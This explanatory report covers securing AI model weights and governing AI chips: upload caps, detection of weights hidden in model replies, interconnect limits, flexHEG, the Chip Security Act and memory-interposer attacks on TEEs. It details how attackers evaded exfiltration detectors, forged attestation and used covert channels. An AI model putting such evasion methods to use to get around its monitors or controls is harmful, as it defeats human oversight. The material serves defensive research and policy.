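Nvidia claims that the DPU now controls all network traffic to and from the server. Much of that traffic never passes through the DPU, however, as a comparison with WWT's description of the same racks shows:

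| Traffic | Path | Role of the BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| To users and storage | Through the BlueField-4 | Inspects the traffic and can block it |
| Between GPUs in different racks, over Ethernet | Through the SuperNICs | Sets the rules that the SuperNICs enforce |
| Between GPUs in different racks, over InfiniBand | Through the SuperNICs | Carries none of it, but can find some information about it in the server's memory |
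| Between GPUs in one rack, over NVLink | Through NVLink switches | None |

Many operators use InfiniBand, a fast type of network, for training. Nvidia describes Astra's back-end rules in terms of Ethernet and does not say whether they also cover InfiniBand. The NVLink gap is easier to assess because NVLink joins all 18 servers in a rack. A cloud company that put two customers in one rack would have to separate them in the NVLink switches.

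Partitioning also doesn't limit how much data crosses a permitted connection. If a server is allowed to send files to a storage system, a thief who controls the server can send the weights there.

### Capping what leaves the data centre

A large model's weights take up so much space that a slow connection can make them hard to steal, even for a thief who controls every server. If a model has N weights of b bits each, and data can leave at r bits per second, a full copy takes

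t = N × b / r

seconds. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 × 10^12 bits. With a cap of 10 megabits per second (10^7 bits), the copy takes 8 × 10^5 seconds, or about nine days.

Nine days might be enough time to notice the theft, but a thief may not need to copy the whole file. RAND (2024) advises developers to assume that the thief will copy only four bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. Part of a model may also be useful by itself. For both reasons, RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which cuts the nine days to less than one.

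RAND's example of a cap is much tighter. It would let researchers run any code they like on the weights in a secure environment, as long as total yearly output stays below 1% of the weights' size. One such server might release 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days | 285 years |
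| A trillion weights, four bits each | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| A tenth of the one-byte file | 100 GB | 22 hours | 29 years |
| A model with 70 billion one-byte weights | 70 GB | 16 hours | 20 years |

RAND also suggests a looser arrangement, in which at most 50 or so approved researchers have accounts, each with a monthly quota of one gigabyte. This is less reassuring, because an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy out 50 gigabytes a month, enough to take a trillion-weight model stored at four bits per weight in ten months.

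#### Why a busy service needs a looser cap

A bandwidth cap must leave room for the service's ordinary replies. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* cites a statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 133 billion tokens, which at two bytes per token requires an average of 25 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second would therefore block more than half of the replies. A cap just high enough to allow all of them would let a thief who took over the whole connection copy a trillion weights of one byte each in under four days.

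The calculation is rough. OpenAI's traffic was spread over several models and presumably several data centres, so any one connection carried less. But Altman's figure dates from early 2024, and services have grown a lot since then. Images also take up far more space than text.

Operators can set a tighter cap by compressing the replies. Redwood Research proposes keeping the strong model in an inner data centre and putting copies of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, in both the inner data centre and an outer one. The weaker model learns to predict the strong model's replies. The inner data centre compresses each reply with arithmetic coding, which uses very few bits for words to which the weaker model gives a high probability. The outer data centre reconstructs the full reply with its own copy of the weaker model and sends it to the user.

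In a small experiment, this method compressed replies to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the 133 billion daily tokens would need only 1.5 megabits per second, and stealing the weights would take two months. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. It proposes that a weaker model write the replies and that the most capable models only answer its short questions.

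A thief would also struggle to use the full capacity of the connection. Replacing customers' replies with pieces of the weights would produce obvious nonsense, so the thief would have to hide the data in the choice of words. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a statistical check that an operator can run after every response to detect such hidden data. The check quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed that the model uses to choose words. Some attackers who did know the seed went undetected for 250 responses by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need more than five years to move a trillion one-byte weights through OpenAI's 133 billion daily tokens. A password or an encryption key is so small that it would still get out almost at once.

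#### What developers and standards writers have published

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls. They limit the rate of outgoing traffic from the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic has not published the limit. It did not claim at launch that the limit was low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being detected, but it expects to reach that point. One side benefit was that engineers had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

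Thieves who control the software that enforces a bandwidth cap can raise it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard meant to protect models from the most capable states, therefore calls for a limit in hardware. It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building, and physically limits the bandwidth of the connections out of them. Redwood Research similarly suggests cables that cannot carry data faster than a set rate, watched by several independent monitors.

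The draft leaves the limit to each organisation. It also states that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. This condition is easier to meet in the draft's main use case, a company that uses its model for internal research, than in a service with millions of customers. However, under the cap, enclaves in different buildings could exchange large files only if someone carried encrypted disks between them, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

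RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further in restricting connections, proposing buildings that use data diodes, which are hardware links that can carry data in only one direction. RAND says operators could build them with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response, because limited connectivity and fixed software would not suit most services.

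Experts disagree about whether caps are worth the trouble. Some of those RAND interviewed for its 2024 report considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate use. Redwood Research's post gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that the limits would be a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. The experts may have had different services in mind, since a cap can be very strong for a research cluster that produces little output but weak for a small model that writes for millions of people.

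Caps of this kind do not prevent intruders from using the model inside the data centre. Someone who controls the data centre can run the model there for their own purposes and take away only the answers.

Data may also leave through a covert channel, which passes information between parts that are not allowed to connect. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that defenders can tolerate slow covert channels. At 5 kilobits per second, copying even a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years.

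### Capping the links between chips

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that repeatedly combine their results. During inference, when the same chips answer users, each copy of the model works largely on its own. A cap on the links between chips could therefore block large-scale training while leaving inference almost unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses such limits as a way to enforce future regulations or agreements on AI training.

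In the "fixed set" version, chips exchange data quickly only within a preset group, or pod. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea to Kulp and colleagues in 2024. To estimate its possible effect, the paper compares the bandwidth needed to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, with the bandwidth needed to answer users. In each training step, every copy of the model must send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of gradients, the corrections to the weights. If a step takes ten seconds, training needs on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs that only answers users needs roughly 1.4 megabytes per second, tens of thousands of times less.

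Proposals for the cap vary widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, which originated in a request for comment from the US Commerce Department. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests about 1 megabit per second, 8,000 times lower, to make large training runs take 100 times longer. A physical switch on the network equipment, visible to inspectors, would impose this limit. Loading a model at that speed would take far too long, so the switch could allow full speed at set intervals, such as once every 48 hours.

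#### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype with two servers, each containing two A100 GPUs. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text prompts averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second, leaving little room below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second.

They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps before the servers combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The prototype still detected the training, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

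Detection is weaker than prevention, though. Under a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to cross the link, but DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take little more than a day. Under the looser proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second, DiLoCo's bursts would have fitted comfortably. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that fixed sets may quickly become ineffective as distributed training improves. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, is another weak point because it consists largely of inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it.

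#### Who enforces the limit, and on how many chips

The prototype measured traffic with software on the servers it was monitoring, so their owner could easily have falsified the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits in external network equipment as feasible in the near term, but limits inside the chips as speculative. DPUs could enforce such limits, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that uses them to limit bandwidth. NVLink bypasses the DPU, so a limit there could not divide an NVL72 rack, and the smallest pod would be 72 GPUs.

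Pods could be much larger than that. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) notes that current specifications allow up to 1,024 accelerators in one fast-linked group with a single layer of switches. A regulator would have to choose a pod size big enough to run the largest models but too small to train them, and faster chips would keep changing both limits. O'Gara and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to replace a broken chip in a pod without giving the owner a way to add extra ones, and how to detect tampering remotely.

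### The export threshold of 2022

The United States has tried to restrict AI chips partly by the speed of their links. Its export rule of October 2022 required a licence to ship a chip to China if the chip exceeded both a threshold for computing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. A chip that stayed below either threshold did not need a licence under this requirement.

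Nvidia's A800 and H800 had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100, but essentially the same computing performance for AI. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 also had 400, compared with 900 for the H100.

Chinese developers trained large models on both the A800 and the H800. Baichuan trained its Baichuan 2 models on 1,024 A800s in 2023. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers compensated for the slower links by sending each token to at most four servers and by moving data while the GPUs were calculating. They reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for communication.

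The Commerce Department dropped the link threshold in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released V3, because chips designed to fall just below it were still powerful enough to train advanced models. The revised rule restricts chips based on their total computing performance and their performance relative to size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has full-speed links but computes much more slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H20 as previously the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally buy. It also cites an estimate that the H200, which US policy has since allowed them to buy, is six times as powerful.

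This history counts against link thresholds, but it does not test the fixed set directly. The 2022 rule limited the speed of each chip's links but not how many chips a buyer could connect. Each of DeepSeek's GPUs could still send about 50 gigabytes per second to other servers over InfiniBand, 50 times the cap in the Commerce Department's request for comment. DeepSeek could hardly have trained V3 in the same way under that cap. A large pod would still have made the training possible, however, since 1,024 H800s linked at full speed could have done the same amount of computing in about four months.

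## What could controls built into AI chips enforce?

Controls built into AI chips could check where a chip is, who may use it and what it computes, and could stop the chip when its owner breaks a rule. Most of these on-chip governance mechanisms are still proposals. The simplest, such as expiring licences and location checks, govern who may use a chip but don't separate the parts of the AI system running on it. A more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), could also make a chip run a powerful model only alongside an approved monitor.

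On-chip governance restricts what the owner of a machine, perhaps a government, can do with it. The controls described so far address different threats. Confidential computing, for example, protects a customer's work from the owner.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, designed flexHEG for ARIA, a British government research agency, with international agreements in mind. Two rival states might both limit AI training if each could check on the other. But neither wants foreign inspectors reading its code, and they may not find a third party that both trust. With flexHEG, the hardware itself would do the checking.

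The design has two parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can read and encrypt the data and instructions that pass in and out, and sign statements about the work. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory. If its sensors detect tampering, it wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

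The owner could use flexHEG only to prove claims, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or how the training worked. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them.

David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, wanted chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not do this, because a chip can't detect malicious intent and nobody could justify so much trust in hardware that had not been widely used. They therefore expect owners to share some information and accept occasional physical inspections.

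### One rule, from approval to enforcement

Suppose several states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe mechanisms that could carry out such a rule:

1. **Approval.** The states write the rule as a firmware update and sign it. Each guarantee processor stores the public keys of n parties and installs the update only if at least k of them have signed it, so no single state can impose a rule alone.
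2. **Installation.** An owner could simply ignore the update. To prevent this, the chip needs a new licence every few months, and each licence names the oldest firmware version it allows. If the licence runs out or the firmware is too old, the guarantee processor stops the chip. Licences can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
3. **Counting.** Every chip in the training run restarts with an empty memory and a counter at zero. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches a log of how many operations each chip has contributed so far.
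4. **Outside data.** A developer could stop just below the limit, save the half-trained model elsewhere and bring it back disguised as training data, with the counter at zero. The guarantee processor therefore accepts large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has vouched for it or has seen it months before. With a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 operations in ten separate runs would take more than two years.
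5. **Enforcement.** When the total reaches 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks further training. If the owner opens the enclosure to reset the counter, the enclosure wipes the keys and can disable the chip for good.

The log in step 3 has a separate entry for each chip because a single running total would count some work twice. Say one chip does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. A single total would add the incoming 3,000 to the local 2,000 and give 5,000. With separate entries, each chip keeps the highest count it has received for every contributor s, written n_s, and computes

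F = Σ n_s

which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data that these chips exchange anyway.

A developer could still get around the limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them. The guarantee processor would detect only ordinary training runs below the threshold. Petrie and colleagues expect such a combination to perform worse than one large model, and suggest setting the limit low enough to account for this workaround. They also propose making developers report their training runs, so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

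### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips:

| Option | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New circuits in the AI chip or on its board | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI | Needs the chip maker's help and cannot reach chips already sold |
| Parts added to existing servers | 2 to 4 years if they fit in easily | An attacker can detach them more easily |
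| New firmware for processors already in the server | 2 to 4 years if it fits in easily | Only the component's maker can sign it, and outsiders cannot easily audit it |
| Software inside TEEs | Near term | Can prove what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else |

Adding new circuits to the leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones. The paper appeared in April 2025 and aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. By its own estimate, chips with the new circuits could not have displaced older ones before the end of 2028, even if the chip makers had started immediately.

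Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the server's network adapter with one that contains a guarantee processor. The adapter already sits on the path between servers, has its own processors and encryption circuits, and can read the GPU's memory directly. But it cannot monitor NVLink traffic within a rack, and when they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory. Nvidia might have to change this before the guarantee processor could check confidential workloads.

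They estimate that the development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their staffing estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and much of the uncertainty is in designing the guarantee processor. Combining everything into a system for real data centres would take additional work.

The figures for overhead per chip are goals and rough calculations. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate data centres costing 1% to 2% more, 5% more if regulations required it, and 20% more with strong political support. They calculate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce those shares.

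#### The enclosure

The enclosure looks like the hardest part. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving a gap an attacker could use. It also makes repairs difficult. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Engineers could not simply open a sealed enclosure each time. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside, which works better in a rack like the NVL72, where central switches connect every GPU, than in Google's grid of chips.

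Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for small security processors for decades, but only four products had the highest rating under the relevant US standard in 2025. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into even the best of them. This would matter more for protecting a model's weights than for enforcing a limit on training. A thief may need to open only one enclosure to steal the weights, while a government may have to open thousands without anyone noticing to escape the limit.

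For that second purpose, a cheaper enclosure might be enough. Seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use can reveal tampering, though they don't stop it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting them to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that they could be deployed in one to three years.

### Licences, off-switches and location checks

Some of the mechanisms in flexHEG could also work alone, with less new hardware.

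An expiring licence is the most reliable way to disable a chip remotely. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any "stop" signal. With an expiring licence, blocking messages doesn't keep the chip running, because it stops unless a new licence arrives. The chip needs a trustworthy clock to know when the licence has run out. It could count processor cycles instead, but then an owner could leave chips idle and save the permitted cycles for later.

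Whoever issues the licences gains a lot of power over the chips' owner. A fallback set of permissions would limit this power, for example by letting unlicensed chips keep working in small groups with slow outside connections, like the fixed sets described in the previous section. But the fallback would have to be permanent to protect the owner, so if it turned out to have a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

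A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server, known as a landmark. The chip signs its answer with a key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark is at most

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, they would have to extract its key and answer from another machine near the landmark, so location checks also depend on physical protection.

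The result is usually precise enough to identify the country. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not detect the attacker described in the second section, who moves a genuine processor to a workbench in the same city. A landmark inside the data centre could make the result far more precise.

| Control | What shipped products have | What remains a proposal | Does it separate parts of an AI system? |
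|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Firmware that runs only with the maker's signature, and a processor in many Intel CPUs that can license features | An AI chip that stops without a fresh licence | Only if the licence names an approved combination of programs |
| Remote disabling | No kill switch in Nvidia's GPUs, according to the company | An off-switch that a government or chip maker controls | No |
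| Location check | Keys that identify a chip, and Nvidia's monitoring software | Compulsory checks, and chips that stop outside a permitted area | No |
| Running a model only with its monitor | TEEs that receive the weights only if they run approved software | A rule that holds even against the chip's owner | Yes |

AI chips already have much of the hardware that these controls need. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small control processors. Petrie and Aarne consider these processors promising because they can directly access the chip's state. But only Nvidia can sign new firmware for them, and an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

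### Running only approved pairs of model and monitor

Petrie and colleagues call the last control in the table "controlled deployment". The guarantee processor encrypts a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. Those devices run the model only if the required safeguards are active. An authority could also sign a model and its safeguards as a safe combination, which chips would then run even without a current licence.

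Controls built into AI chips could let a developer place its model in a country it doesn't trust. The host country would get private access that nobody could withdraw, while the developer would know that the host could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

A developer can already build something similar with confidential computing, by making the monitor part of the program that its key service approves. FlexHEG would protect better against whoever holds the hardware. It could also constrain the developer, which today controls the key service and can approve a version without the monitor at any time.

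Even so, the guarantee processor could confirm that the monitor was running, but not that it would recognise dangerous behaviour. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation looks the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

Controlled deployment also doesn't replace the boundary between the planner and its tools. An agent's tools usually run on ordinary processors, often in another building. The guarantee processor could ensure that a monitor reads the model's output before it leaves the enclosure, but systems such as Airlock would still have to control what a tool does with that output afterwards.

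### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect advanced AI chips smuggled to China. The Senate version would give exporters 180 days to add location verification and require them to report diversion or tampering, according to the summary *Chip Security Act*. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) in August would allow a year to add location verification.

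The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*).

The committee's version doesn't necessarily require anything new in the chip. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among these and have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that periodic inspections may not be random, so an owner who knows the schedule could move chips before the inspectors arrive.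 The clause that sets the requirement calls for a reliable way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, but doesn't require an off-switch.

Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) repeats Foster's account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia never put the statement in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

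Nvidia has started to track chips with software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. The software can also track chips for US government audits. It works for cooperative customers, but a smuggler would presumably avoid installing it or disconnect the chips.

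The bill was close to passing at the start of December. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who needed to approve it, did so on 3 December. As of 4 December, it had not become law, and the final text of the defence bill was still to come.

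### The dispute over backdoors

Supporters of on-chip controls argue that they would allow more trade. Without them, a government can block or allow a chip's export, but has little influence over what happens to the chip afterwards. RAND's Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, who proposed expiring licences in 2024, were looking for technical features that would justify exempting some chips from export restrictions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued the same year in *Secure, Governable Chips* that many chips already had much of the necessary security hardware. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that location checks would let officials approve more exports without losing track of the chips, and would not enable government surveillance.

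Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected kill switches and backdoors in August 2025. He argued that a deliberate weakness in a chip would help hackers and hostile states, because its designers can't ensure that only the right people will use it. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber didn't object to optional software that the customer controls. Some customers now have to use Fleet Intelligence, so it fits that description less well.

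In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, citing calls in the US for tracking features in exported chips. A year later, Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Reber's objection is strong against expiring licences and off-switches. Anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could issue their own, and anyone who disrupted the licensing service could eventually stop every chip that depended on it. Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers might steal authorisation keys, and that a state might plant a flaw in flexHEG to sabotage a rival's AI chips. The objection is weaker against a location check that only makes the chip sign a reply. Such a check adds code that could contain bugs, but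 it doesn't let anyone stop the chip.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) rely mainly on openness to address the worry about backdoors. Anyone could inspect the design and source code, experts from rival countries would review the reasons for each design choice, and inspectors could take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match the published design. Aarne and Petrie admit that publication alone is not enough, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in two published encryption standards. A deliberate weakness in a physical enclosure would be even harder to find, because the design of secure enclosures is a less mature field than cryptography.

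If rival blocs still could not agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This should stop either side from secretly relaxing the rules or leaking data, but it would raise the overhead from perhaps 5% to 10%. It would also make sabotage easier, because either processor could lock the device by producing a wrong output. A state that fears a foreign kill switch would have good reason to refuse this design. It might prefer chips that only verify claims and cannot block anything, which Petrie and colleagues also propose.

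These replies apply to an open design that does not yet exist. The Chip Security Act would cover chips on sale now, and a foreign buyer who suspects a hidden off-switch cannot rule it out by reading Nvidia's firmware, because that firmware is largely closed.

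## How have these protections been broken?

Researchers have broken all three processor TEEs that customers can rent today: Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP. Some attacks need a few minutes at the server and a circuit board that costs less than 50 euros. Others need only control of the host's software, which these designs are supposed to withstand. AMD and Intel have released or scheduled fixes for most of the software flaws, but neither company promises protection against physical attacks. Researchers have also recovered users' prompts from language models inside TDX virtual machines without breaking the encryption.

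### Attacks on the memory wires

The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. A passive interposer only records the encrypted traffic, while an active one interferes with it.

WireTap is a passive attack on SGX by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers built an interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted a server's attestation key.

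Battering RAM, an active attack by a team at KU Leuven and two British universities, used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros to access protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reported that the same team had broken AMD's protections in 2024 with $10 of equipment. The chip makers responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypassed. KU Leuven says the remaining weakness is in the hardware architecture, which makes it hard to repair.

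*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that both attacks were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and therefore harder to tap. Earlier research had estimated that a memory-tapping setup would cost around $170,000.

In October 2025, the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5 with an attack called TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the setup again cost less than $1,000, and that a hobbyist could assemble the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attack takes about three minutes and that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. Anyone who owns the server already has that control.

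TEE.fail recovered the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation, even though the machine was fully patched and Intel's own checks rated it as trusted. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, it recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The OpenSSL code was designed not to leak secrets through its timing, and Zen 5 has a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but neither defence helps against someone who reads the ciphertext directly from the memory wires.

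DDRop followed in September 2026. Its interposer runs at full speed, while earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow down the memory, which made them easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interposer makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor has no way to check its age.

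DDRop works even if the confidential virtual machine has no bugs. On TDX, the researchers used it to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. As with TEE.fail, the attacker needs control of the server's software as well as brief physical access, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

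| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | TEEs affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | SGX, SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Old data in place of new, forged attestation on TDX |

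Better encryption alone would not stop all four attacks. TEE.fail depends on the repetition in AES-XTS, so ciphertext that never repeated would defeat it. DDRop doesn't read the ciphertext, so stopping it requires a way to check that data are current. Neither change can be made to existing chips with a software update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not alter the encryption engine with microcode, a processor's updatable low-level instructions.

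### Why one leaked key damages trust elsewhere

An attestation key belongs to one machine, but customers anywhere may rely on signatures made with it. In the earlier example, a company's key service released the decryption key for its weights after checking that a genuine chip had signed the report. An attacker with a leaked Intel key can sign a false report that the approved program is running inside TDX. The key service would then send the decryption key even if the program were running on an ordinary computer with no protection.

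The attacker can take the key from a server of their own, so the security of the company's usual data centre doesn't prevent this. Intel can revoke a certificate only after it learns that a key has leaked.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on real products, including dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX. With forged reports, they broke the guarantees TDX gives every application built on dstack. Two of their examples, a tool for running data-analysis notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, ran without any TEE while passing Nvidia's attestation.

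The researchers took a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to break the GPU or forge its signature. The customer relies on the CPU's report to establish that the GPU belongs to the same machine. Once that report is false, the GPU's report proves only that a protected GPU exists somewhere. This is the relay problem that Nertney and Gilson described for racks of GPUs.

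A single break does more damage in systems whose machines share secrets. In Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX, every participating server holds the same master key. The researchers extracted one server's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to all of the network's confidential data without needing to forge an attestation.

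An attacker may not need a leaked key to misdirect a customer. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways to tie attestation to the connection in attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption used on the web. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that all seven allowed relay attacks, in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Affected products include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

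Customers can reduce these risks by checking which machine they are dealing with. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to verify that their servers were in known clouds or to accept only particular processors. An attacker then can't use a key stolen from a processor that isn't on the approved list. Sakurai's certificates, described in the second section, work on the same principle.

### The dispute over physical access

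Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD takes the same position. They argue that server TEEs are meant for data centres, where the operator controls who can reach the machines. They also had a practical reason to weaken the encryption. Chuang and colleagues note that the older, stronger version of SGX could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for a large language model, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

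The researchers reply that many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at any location, as long as it passes attestation. KU Leuven argues that even in a professional data centre, maintenance staff or a government could get to the motherboard, and that Battering RAM would leave no trace. Such attacks no longer need a laboratory or expensive equipment, though some users of TEEs had dismissed them on those grounds.

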